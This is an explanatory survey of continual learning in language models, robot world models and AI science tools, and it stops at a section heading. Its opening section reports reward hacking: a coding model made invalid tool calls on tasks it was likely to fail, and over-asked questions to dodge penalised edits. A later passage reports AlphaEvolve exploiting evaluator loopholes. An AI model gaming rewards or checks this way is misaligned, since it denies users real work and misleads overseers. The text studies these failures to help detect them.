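A reward only approximates what a developer wants, so training can teach a model to earn reward in ways the developer didn't intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of this reward hacking in Composer.

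One involved tool calls, the commands that Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Suppose that a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and genuine attempts at a hard task succeed one time in ten. The average reward for a genuine attempt is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, while an invalid call brings no penalty. Training therefore makes genuine attempts less likely, and invalid calls replace them. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

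In the other, subtler hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged it from asking more questions. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. Otherwise, the share of replies with edits would have dropped steeply.

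Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes hacks easier to notice. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and object when it goes wrong. This argument is convincing for faults that users notice quickly, but less so for code that works today and causes trouble months later, because Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour.

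Tests that compare each checkpoint with the previous one can also miss gradual changes. If the editing rate fell by half a percent with each release, no single comparison would look alarming, but with a release every five hours, the rate would fall by about 15 percent in a week. Narrow training can also affect a model's values (see the section on measured goal drift).

### Forgetting old tasks and failing to learn new ones

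Composer only has to write code. Training that moves between different kinds of task runs into two further problems. The first is catastrophic forgetting, which occurs because many tasks share the same weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures it with backward transfer:

BWT = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k})

K is the number of tasks, R_{k,k} is the score on task k immediately after training on it, and R_{K,k} is the score on the same task after training on all K tasks. The sum leaves out the last task because no further training follows it. If the coding assistant scores 60 on pandas tasks after training on them, and 45 after further training on a second library, its backward transfer is −15.

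In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) repeated the Manchu and Kalamang translation test from the work on Hope and added ordinary fine-tuning to the comparison. Fine-tuning did even worse than in-context learning on at least one of the two languages, so storing the material in the weights did not make it last.

The second problem is loss of plasticity, in which training on one task leaves a model less able to learn the next. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, trained 8-billion-weight models with RL on either maths or physics, then on HoVer-hard, a task that requires checking claims against several documents. The maths-trained model's accuracy on HoVer-hard fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there until the experiment ended at step 400. The same model without the maths training learned the task far better.

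The drop was much smaller after training on physics. The model scored 19.9 percent on HoVer-hard, compared with 24.2 percent for one prepared with a gentler method that Tiwari and colleagues propose. A score that drops to zero and never recovers may reflect a failed training run, so the physics result is probably a better guide to ordinary drops.

### Changing the model less

Most remedies limit how much of the model changes, or how far it changes. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. In LoRA, the most common kind, a layer uses W + BA in place of its weight matrix W, where B and A are narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-32 adapter for W contains 2 × 4,096 × 32, or about 262,000, less than 2 percent as many.

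Removing the adapter restores the old model. A developer could also keep a separate adapter for each customer, though serving the model would cost somewhat more. But Behrouz and colleagues note that adapters do not prevent forgetting if the developer keeps training the same one.

Sparse updates are more selective. In sparse memory fine-tuning, the model has many memory slots, each input uses only a few, and training changes only those. A correction to how pandas stores dates would leave most of the memory unchanged.

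Self-distillation trains a model to match its own predictions under better conditions. In the original version, one copy of the model has worked examples in its context window and another copy does not. Training adjusts the second copy to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p(y) is the probability of output y from the copy with the examples, and q(y) is the probability from the copy without them. Suppose the first copy assigns probability 0.9 to the new pandas syntax and 0.1 to the old, while the second assigns 0.5 to each. The divergence is 0.37, and it reaches zero when the two copies agree. For the coding assistant, the first copy could read the pandas release notes, and the second would learn to write similar code without them.

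On-policy RL also tends to keep a model close to where it started, because it adjusts the probabilities of answers that the model already gives. A common version, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and gives each one a relative score:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average for the group and σ is the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely. If all eight are wrong, none of them stands out and the model learns nothing from the question.

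Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier work that measured these shifts as the KL divergence between a model before and after training. In that work, on-policy RL tended to reach solutions with a small divergence, and models that shifted more forgot more.

### Eight methods on one model

In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B. GEPA and ACE revise the prompt. Two others use supervised training, one through ordinary fine-tuning and the other through a form of self-distillation with the previous stage's model as the teacher. GRPO and SDPO use RL, and SDPO trains the model to prefer its higher-scoring answers. The last two compress context, one into a small trained component and the other through in-place test-time training.

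In one test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, and then to answer biology questions. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 percent, but the score fell nearly back to its starting level after the biology stage. Forgetting can therefore happen in a prompt as well as in weights. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks. The compression methods showed no steady improvement.

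The test most relevant to an outdated coding assistant used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers trained the model in three rounds and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its wording matched the correct answer. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring up to 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation appeared to do more damage, with its score on unchanged facts falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above its baseline on changed facts without a similar loss on unchanged ones.

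Many of the supposed changes were only reformatted names or reordered lists. The researchers removed these and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. The damage from self-distillation then disappeared, but it still failed to teach the model the new facts. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 in the last round, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, and most of the other methods showed no improvement. A gap of 0.05 on 50 questions is weak evidence, especially from a single run. The weight-training methods made only about 16 updates per round, so longer training might have taught the model more.

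In another test, a model predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. Its accuracy on later years rose to about 62 percent with self-distillation but fell with GRPO. Each year had only 50 test reports, and a model that always answered "up" would do well whenever most prices rose, so the 62 percent may not reflect real skill. The fall with GRPO is more informative, because GRPO may reinforce wrong answers when rewards are noisy, and user reactions are noisy too. This noise is also why Cursor needed large batches of interactions to make progress.

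The last test used chains of web tasks in which each step depended on the one before. A playbook written by ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Fine-tuning took the 8-billion-weight model from zero to 40 percent, but its training examples came from a stronger model, so this result does not show that the smaller model learned from its own experience.

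### Dividing the work between text and weights

Fast-Slow Training, which Tiwari and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines prompt revision with RL. In each cycle, GEPA first revises a set of prompts using the problems the model will train on next. RL then updates the weights six times while the prompts stay fixed, and the model attempts each problem under several prompts. Because the prompts can hold details of the current task, the weights do not have to.

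On two tasks, the method matched the best score of RL alone in a third as many training steps. On maths, RL needed 1.4 times as many steps as the method. At equal accuracy, the method kept the model closer to its starting point than RL did, with up to 70 percent less KL divergence. In the plasticity experiment, a model trained with the method on maths then learned HoVer-hard almost as well as a model without the maths training.

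The difference was also large when training moved through three tasks, with 200 steps on each. On the second task, predicting the output of a piece of code, RL alone raised accuracy from 18.5 to 21.1 percent, while Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8 percent. Fast-Slow Training should also make part of the revision easier to oversee, because that part is written in text.

### A sleep phase

Google Research's blog post *The sleep framework* (October 27, 2026) describes another way to make recent learning last. The primary paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz et al., June 2026; earlier version September 2025), describes a model that alternates between a wake phase, when it takes in new material, and a sleep phase, when it receives little or no input and moves what it has learned into more stable weights.

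The design builds on Hope, in which some blocks of weights update faster than others. Before a fast block changes and loses recent knowledge, the system consolidates that knowledge in three steps:

1. It calculates the fast block's update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights, much like an adapter, to the next slower block. It trains only these, until the model with the pending update behaves like the model before it.
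3. It applies the update, switches on the new weights and clears those that earlier sleep phases had added to the fast block.

The older weights in the slow block stay fixed during consolidation, so new knowledge cannot overwrite them. But the model then needs more weights as it learns. Behrouz and colleagues suggest including spare weights from the start and switching them on when needed, though a system in use for years might run out of them.

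In the second part of sleep, the model writes practice material about what it has recently read. The system trains separate copies on different pieces and rewards the model for pieces that improve a copy's performance. Behrouz and colleagues call this dreaming, but it changes weights, whereas Anthropic's method of the same name edits notes. They tested it with questions about passages that the model had studied but could no longer see:

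| Method | Score after one passage | Score after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that also writes its own training material | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the self-written material, and SEAL already achieved much of that gain. The added weights also made only a small difference on maths. Qwen3-8B scored 79.2 percent on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the full consolidation method and 78.2 percent without the added weights. The method's advantage may be larger over long sequences of tasks, where forgetting has more time to accumulate.

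### Habits, beliefs and concepts

Live retraining has most clearly improved models' habits. Tab withholds more of the suggestions that users would reject, and Composer makes edits that users keep more often. The experiments with Wikipedia and study passages tested whether retraining could update models' beliefs, with mixed results.

The broken tool calls may have involved a concept shift. To break calls mainly on tasks it was likely to fail, Composer needed some internal estimate of its chances of success, and training gave that estimate a new effect on its behaviour. Tab may have formed a new concept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain presume that it learned an internal estimate of whether the user will accept a suggestion, which would be a new concept if Tab drew no such distinction before. But they did not look for the estimate inside the model or test whether removing it would change Tab's suggestions.

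The translation experiments come closer to testing whether a system forms new concepts, although most words in a new language are new names for familiar things. None of this work has shown that a deployed system formed a new concept in its weights through use.

Rewards alone are also a poor way to acquire a new concept. If the coding assistant never writes `pd.col`, users can't accept it and RL has nothing to reinforce. The assistant would first have to encounter the syntax in its context window, perhaps in the release notes or a user's code. If it then used `pd.col` successfully, rewards could make that use more common. Self-distillation could do the same by training the assistant to match a copy of itself that has the release notes in context. Either way, the assistant would have to understand the concept in context before training could make it permanent.

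## Reinforcement-learning agents that plan with a learned model

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that a language model such as Composer uses the same network to predict the world and choose actions. Many model-based reinforcement-learning agents separate the two, with a world model that learns to predict the next state of the surroundings and the reward that will follow an action. The agent tries out actions on these predictions, a process researchers call imagination. The separation makes it easier to tell which part of a system has changed. Much of the evidence comes from robots, whose surroundings and bodies can change without warning.

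### The parts of a Dreamer agent

Dreamer is a family of such agents. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. DreamerV3 has a world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state.

At time t, the agent receives an observation xₜ, such as a camera image and a set of joint angles. The world model first updates its recurrent state hₜ, a running summary of the past:

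hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ₋₁ is the last action and zₜ₋₁ is the last latent variable, a compact code for the situation at that moment. An encoder then produces the new latent variable from the summary and the observation:

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

The symbol ~ means that the model draws the value from a probability distribution. In imagination there is no observation, so another network predicts the latent variable from the summary alone:

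ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

Two further networks take both hₜ and zₜ as input. One predicts the reward, and the other reconstructs the observation, which forces the code to retain information about it. Training reduces both networks' errors. It also reduces the KL divergence between q and p, so the imagined code comes to resemble the one the agent would get from its sensors.

The model imagines a sequence by starting from a recorded situation, then repeatedly taking an action from the actor and predicting the next h and z, for up to 16 steps. The critic estimates the reward beyond that point. Training then makes the actor more likely to choose actions that led to high total predicted reward. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor without looking ahead.

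### MuZero's three functions

MuZero, a DeepMind program for board and video games, does look ahead at every move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build it from three functions (the letters are unrelated to Dreamer's):

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f suggests promising moves (p) and estimates the eventual outcome (v). In board games, MuZero ran 800 simulations with these functions before each move. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the games' rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi.

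MuZero has no decoder, and its hidden state only has to support predictions of rewards, moves and outcomes, not match the board. The Othello networks that grouped positions by their legal moves show how far such a state can differ from a full description.

MuZero uses g in every search, so a change to g can affect the next move. In Dreamer, a change to the predictor p affects behaviour only after the actor has trained on new imagined sequences. A change to Dreamer's encoder affects behaviour at once, because the encoder's output is the actor's input.

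### Updating the state and updating the rules

The claim that either kind of agent "updates its world model" as it moves can refer to two processes. The first is state estimation. At every step, Dreamer uses the same weights to compute new values of h and z, which revises its estimate of where things are and how they are moving. The second is changing the rules that predict what happens next, which usually requires updating the weights through training.

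Suppose a robot's model contains the rule

x′ = x + k·a

where x is its position, a is the number of strides and k is the length of a stride. The model has learned that k is 10 cm, but damage has cut the true value to 5 cm. The robot starts at 0, takes one stride and predicts that it will reach 10 cm. Its camera shows 5 cm, so state estimation corrects the position to 5. For the next stride the model predicts 15 cm, and the robot reaches 10. The position is right after every correction, but the next prediction is always 5 cm too far. If the robot plans ten strides ahead, its plan is off by half a metre. Training that changes k to 5 removes the error.

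The distinction between the two is less clear if the robot trained with many stride lengths. Its network may then have learned to infer k from the last few steps and carry the estimate in its recurrent state, much as a language model adapts to its context. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that estimates physical properties of its own body. While it walked, researchers suddenly cut the joint ranges of its front right leg to 30 percent of normal. The robot kept that foot on the ground like a crutch and shifted work to the other legs. A version without adaptation failed badly.

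The changes that state estimation can handle therefore depend on which changes the training covered. State estimation corresponds to the in-context level described by Pacchiardi and colleagues, while retraining the rules belongs to their parameter-based level.

### A robot with a damaged leg

The table applies this to several things that might happen to a walking robot.

| Event | Updating the state | Retraining the rules |
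|---|---|---|
| A push of a kind the robot met in training | Registers the tilt, so the actor can respond | Not needed |
| Stiff joints, after training with many joint ranges | Can infer the new range within a few steps | May refine the gait |
| Slow motors in one leg, never met in training | Registers each stumble but keeps predicting normal strides | Can learn how the leg now moves |
| A failed joint sensor | May fill in the missing value for a short time | Can learn to rely on other sensors, but can't recover what none of them measure |

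In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) trained a DreamerV3 agent for 25 million steps in simulation to control ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They then cut the speed of the three motors in its right hind leg to a third, and the robot began to trip and sometimes fall.

The agent notices such a change by comparing its predictions with what happens. For each measured quantity x it computes

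e = (1/n) Σᵢ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|

where x̂ is the predicted value and n is 15 steps. Looking several steps ahead magnifies small faults. In the stride example, an error of 5 cm per step produces an average error of 40 cm over 15 steps. The agent averages e over all the quantities and tracks the error in predicted reward separately. If either moves more than three standard deviations from its usual value, the agent starts to retrain its world model and actor on new experience.

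Over nine runs, the simulated robot took an average of about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, to walk steadily again. In one further run, the measurements never settled and the system ended the attempt.

Domberg and Schildbach also moved an agent from simulation to a real model car at one-tenth scale. Its driving stabilised after about eight minutes, and its reward matched its level in simulation after roughly half an hour. They then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce grip. The car sometimes spun in corners, the reward fell by about 20 percent, and the agent learned to drive a little more slowly. The prediction error for the car's rate of turning rose sharply, but the average prediction error hardly changed, so a monitor that tracks only the average could miss a fault like this.

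The agent discards experience from before the change, because training on old data could make it take corners too fast. It also doesn't try to preserve earlier skills, so a robot might have to relearn its normal walk after a mechanic repairs its leg, unless someone has kept the old checkpoint.

Some methods help damaged robots adapt without revising a world model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modelling, in which a robot learns how its body now behaves, with methods that adjust its actions directly. Self-modelling needs more data but can handle very large changes. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) describes a simulated robot that uses predictions about its possible gaits to choose a few for short tests, then selects one. This improved the final gait after amputations,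 fractures and locked joints. But choosing among gaits may leave the robot without an accurate model of its new body, which it would need for an unfamiliar task.

### Robots that learned while they worked

Before these experiments, *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) had used an earlier version of Dreamer to train four physical robots as they operated, without simulators. One process controlled each robot while another continuously trained the world model, actor and critic on the growing record of experience.

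In a single training run, a four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. The researchers then knocked it over repeatedly with a pole. Within ten more minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get back on its feet quickly after hard ones. Two robot arms took 8 to 10 hours to learn to move objects between bins, reaching 2.5 and 3.1 objects per minute.

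One of the arms, an XArm, stood near large windows and had trained after dark. At sunrise, strong light fell across the scene and the arm's performance collapsed. It recovered in about five hours, faster than it could have learned from scratch. The arm and the objects still moved as before, but the images looked very different, so the encoder probably had to change most. State estimation depends on learned weights too, and it can fail even when the model's learned rules of motion are still right.

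In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), researchers collected about 30 minutes of data from a legged robot in each of two conditions, carrying a 15 kg load and moving on oily plastic. They used the data to update the robot's model of motion, then retrained its controller on movements simulated by the updated model. The original controller had failed all five trials in each condition. The retrained one succeeded in four of five with the load and all five on the plastic. The test was small, but it suggests that half an hour of data can be enough to revise a model without letting the robot retrain itself as it works.

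### Current models that stay fixed

The larger world models of 2025 and 2026 learn from recorded data and then stay fixed. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned from about 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft. The researchers first trained a tokenizer to compress the video frames and froze it. They then trained a transformer to predict the compressed frames. During imagination training they froze the transformer too, and changed only the small networks that choose actions and estimate future reward.

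Dreamer 4 never practised in Minecraft itself. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of 1,000 test episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7 percent. People take about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond. The world model's context covers 9.6 seconds, so it can adapt only to what it has seen in that time.

V-JEPA 2, from Meta, also predicts in a compressed space but has no decoder. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and froze it. They then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video from robot arms. The user supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the robot looks for the actions a that minimise

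‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here, s is the position of the arm, z is the encoded camera image, P is the predicted code after the actions, and z_g is the code of the photograph. The robot takes the first action, then makes a new plan from a new camera image. The same weights controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the predictor from 300 million to 8 billion weights and trained it on data from 12 types of robot, again with a frozen encoder. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67 percent of attempts at grasping, 50 percent at lifting and 27 percent at moving an object to a new place. The model did not learn during deployment. In simulation, no version could push an object towards a target until its training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, so the improvements came from more training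 before release.

| System | How it chooses actions | What it learns while operating |
|---|---|---|
| DayDreamer's robots | Actor trained in imagination | World model, actor and critic, all the time |
| Dreamer 4 | Actor trained in imagination | Nothing in its weights |
| V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA | Search for a predicted result close to the goal image | Nothing in their weights |
| Domberg and Schildbach's agent | Actor trained in imagination | World model and actor, after a detected change |

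Domberg and Schildbach say that learned robot controllers typically have fixed weights in deployment. Their own model car and the DayDreamer robots learned while operating, but these were research machines. Engineers have long used adaptive control in many practical systems to adjust a controller's numbers as conditions change. They have to write the equations by hand, though, so the controller can correct a value such as k but can't add a new kind of quantity.

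Safety is one reason to keep weights fixed. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. Domberg and Schildbach consider this unacceptable in most real settings. They suggest that an inspection robot with a damaged joint should perhaps learn only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. A rover stuck on another planet would have to keep trying.

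### Sutton's proposal for agents that keep creating features

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wants agents to do much more of their learning after release. In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), he argued that the world is too big for designers to supply all the abstractions an agent needs: "You have to be able to get more complex [at runtime]." He proposes an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, as galtay explains in notes on an earlier talk. Knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following its options.

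MIT CSAIL lists five steps that an OaK agent would repeat. Applied to the robot with a damaged leg, they might go as follows:

1. Create a new feature, such as "the right hind foot is dragging".
2. Pose a subproblem of achieving a feature, in this case "the right hind foot is clear of the ground".
3. Learn to solve it, for instance by leaning left and lifting the hip.
4. Learn a model of what the solution leads to, such as a clear foot but a slower walk.
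5. Use that model in planning, so that the robot leans before it reaches a step.

If the feature then affected the robot's plans, it would be a new operative concept, and the agent could build further features on it. The agent would also set itself subgoals in terms that no designer had chosen or checked.

Every part of an OaK agent would learn continually. Each weight would have its own step size, the η of the earlier equations, and the agent would learn these step sizes too. This design continues *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), in which any process that builds representations or subtasks runs at every time step.

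OaK is still mainly a research programme. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) presents it as Sutton's vision, and the MIT notice announces an outline and pointers to separate works that contribute to it. Long-running networks have to avoid catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity, which stopped the maths-trained model from learning a new task. In 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton thinks current deep-learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas" before they can support this. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the company hopes one day to run an agent on 20 watts.

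### Where the reward sits

In Dreamer, the actor trains on rewards that a network predicts from h and z. If further training changes what the numbers in z stand for, a reward network that hasn't changed can respond to something different.

Suppose z contains two numbers, how upright a robot is and how fast it walks, and the predicted reward is

r̂ = 0·z₁ + 1·z₂

A robot standing still has the code (1, 0) and a predicted reward of 0. One walking at half speed has (1, 0.5) and a predicted reward of 0.5. Suppose retraining leads the encoder to store speed first and uprightness second. The other parts of the world model can adjust to the new order and predict as accurately as before. But if the reward network stays the same, standing still has the code (0, 1) and walking has (0.5, 1), so both get a predicted reward of 1. An actor trained on these predictions would get no extra reward for walking.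 Real changes to a latent space are unlikely to be this simple, but they can have a similar effect.

Dreamer normally avoids this by training the reward network together with the rest of the world model. MuZero does the same with its dynamics function, which produces the reward. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap note that a developer who trains Dreamer 4's whole transformer in imagination has to keep applying the prediction and reward losses, or the parts they train may stop working. They give this as a design requirement and don't report what happens without it.

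This protection depends on a supply of true rewards. Sunrise changed the XArm's camera images but not its reward for grasping, which came from the closing of its gripper, so the reward network could adjust to the new images. Domberg and Schildbach's car could measure its speed and collisions. A household robot may have no instrument that measures whether a room is tidy. Without one, nothing would correct its reward network if its encoder kept learning after release.

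Designers also have to keep the goal from distorting the predictions. If the actor's training could change the world model, that training might raise the imagined reward by making the model predict good outcomes. Wu and colleagues therefore block the actor and critic from altering the world model. In Dreamer 4, the parts of the transformer that predict the future have no access to the current task.

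Even an accurate reward signal can become unsuitable when the body changes. The DayDreamer robot's reward included a term for its four knee angles:

r = 1 − ¼ Σᵢ |qᵢ − 1.0|

The robot received no reward for walking forward unless this term and similar ones for the rest of its posture were at least 0.7. If one knee jammed 1.3 units from its target and the other three were exactly on target, the term would be 0.675, and the robot would receive no reward for walking, however well its world model had learned to predict the damaged leg.

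V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA use a photograph as their goal instead of a reward network, and their frozen encoder keeps the meaning of the photograph's code constant. A developer could therefore retrain the predictor to reflect a worn joint without changing what counts as reaching the goal. Other designs, including *H-JEPA* (2026), train the encoder and predictor together. If that training continued after release, the developer would at least have to encode the photograph again. The new encoder might also measure closeness to the goal differently, for example by giving more weight to the lighting than to the position of a cup. The developer would then also have to translate the goal from the old world model to the new one.

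## AI tools for scientific discovery

AI tools for science are a good place to look for new concepts because they are meant to discover what nobody knows yet. By contrast, a robot that retrains after losing power in one leg learns something a mechanic could have explained. The scientific tools differ in what changes while they work.

| System | What it does | What changes while it works |
|---|---|---|
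| AlphaFold | Predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence | Nothing |
| AlphaEvolve | Searches for better programs | A population of programs |
| Kosmos | Analyses data and reads papers to answer a research question | A shared record of findings |
| AlphaProof | Proves mathematical statements | Weights, through training on variants of one problem |
| TTT-Discover | Searches for one very good solution | Weights, through training on one problem |
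| DreamCoder | Learns to write short programs | A library of functions and a small neural network |

AlphaFold is frozen in the strict sense of Pacchiardi and colleagues. Google DeepMind has used it to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, most of which nobody had measured, and no prediction affected the next. If a laboratory finds that a prediction is wrong, the model will make much the same mistake when someone runs it again. A system can therefore produce new facts without revising itself, so a discovery alone is not evidence that the system has formed a new concept.

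### One generation of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, keeps a database of programs and uses language models to improve them (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). The user supplies a simple starting program and writes a separate evaluator, a function that gives each solution one or more scores.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, give a small example. The task is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. One generation might go like this:

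1. The system draws a parent program from the database, along with a few others as inspiration. Suppose the parent adds lines at random.
2. It puts these programs, their scores and the user's advice into a prompt.
3. A language model writes a change to the parent, such as adding lines in a symmetric pattern.
4. The system applies the change and runs the new program, which draws its lines.
5. The evaluator counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden loop.
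6. The new program joins the database with its score. The higher the score, the more likely it is to become a parent.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the database's ranking methods also balance a program's score against properties such as its length, so one early success doesn't crowd out every other approach.

Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for an object instead of programs that build it directly. Each search program has a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A single call to a language model can then start a search through millions of candidates.

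The weights of AlphaEvolve's language models stay the same throughout. What the system has learned about a problem is stored in a database of programs, and each prompt includes only a few of them. This is storage-based learning with programs in place of notes. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to customers, who define their own evaluators.

On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time, which leaves roughly 5 percent where it fell short. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's method of 1969 needs 49. A method that multiplies k-by-k matrices with m multiplications also works on larger ones, because it can treat whole blocks as single entries. For n-by-n matrices, the number of multiplications then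 grows as n to the power

log m / log k

This exponent is 2.807 for Strassen's method and 2.792 for AlphaEvolve's. Other methods had already lowered it to about 2.37 for very large matrices, so the discovery was an improvement in one setting but did not lower the best known exponent.

The evaluator protects AlphaEvolve from a language model's false claims, since a program that doesn't work gets a low score. It doesn't protect against mistakes in the evaluator itself. Georgiev and colleagues saw the system exploit loopholes, which they call cheating, but don't report how often this happened. For example, if an evaluator checks that a function is positive only at separate points, the system could submit a function that dips below zero between those points. Google Research argues in *AI as a research partner* that any AI discovery in mathematics needs either a proof that a computer can confirm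 or an expert to certify it.

AlphaEvolve also depends on what its users know. In one problem about small sets of points in a finite grid, it found much smaller sets once the researchers told it that such sets existed, without explaining how to build them. Nobody can give that hint about an open problem. Setting up a problem usually took Georgiev and colleagues a few hours at most, but their problems came from the literature and mostly had an obvious score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

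Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but depend on a combination of standard ideas that people would take too long to find. They don't recommend it for problems that require deep new insights.

### One cycle of Kosmos

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, revises a written record of findings. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, call this record a structured world model, which fits the broad sense of the term. A scientist starts the run with a dataset and a research objective. Each cycle then has four steps:

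1. Kosmos reads the world model and proposes up to ten tasks.
2. Several copies of two agents carry them out in parallel. One agent writes and runs code to analyse the data, and the other searches the literature.
3. Kosmos adds summaries of their results to the world model.
4. It uses the updated world model to propose the next tasks, or stops if it judges the objective complete.

A Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, its agents write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Kosmos ends the run by writing three or four reports, in which every statement cites a paper or a code notebook.

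In one run, Kosmos analyzed data on gene activity in mice of different ages to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which Alzheimer's disease affects early, become vulnerable with age. It found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active in these neurons than in resilient ones. Its literature agent identified the gene's product as a flippase, an enzyme that helps keep certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos returned to the data and found that the gene's activity fell with age. It then tested whether other flippases made up for the loss, but nine of them had declined as well. So it proposed that the fats become exposed on the outside of the neuron, where they signal microglia, the brain's immune cells, to remove it. Microglial genes that respond to this signal had become more active, as the hypothesis predicted.

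Each result changed the record that Kosmos used to choose its next task. The researchers found the same pattern, but weaker, in an independent dataset. Gene activity is only indirect evidence and doesn't show that microglia actually remove these neurons. Flippases and the removal signal were already familiar concepts in biology. The run added the belief that they explain why these particular neurons are vulnerable.

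To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues asked experts to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts supported 79.4 percent of them overall. They supported 85.5 percent of the statements about data analysis (47 of 55), 82.1 percent of the claims from the literature (23 of 28) and 57.9 percent of the statements that combined or interpreted results (11 of 19). Because the last group had only 19 statements, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent.

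Interpretations are also the most likely to shape the next set of tasks. A false one could misdirect later cycles, much as Claude's false note about Mt. Moon did in *Pokémon Red*, and scientists can't intervene between cycles to correct it. Mitchener and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They report that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and confuse statistical significance with scientific importance, and that separate runs may not reach the same discoveries.

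Seven groups of collaborating scientists estimated that a 20-cycle run did work that would have taken them about six months. An estimate based on the number of papers and analyses gives about four months. Neither estimate includes the work of checking the results. A typical discovery in a report rests on 25 claims. At the measured error rate, about five of those would be wrong, and an expert has to find out which.

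### Training on a single problem

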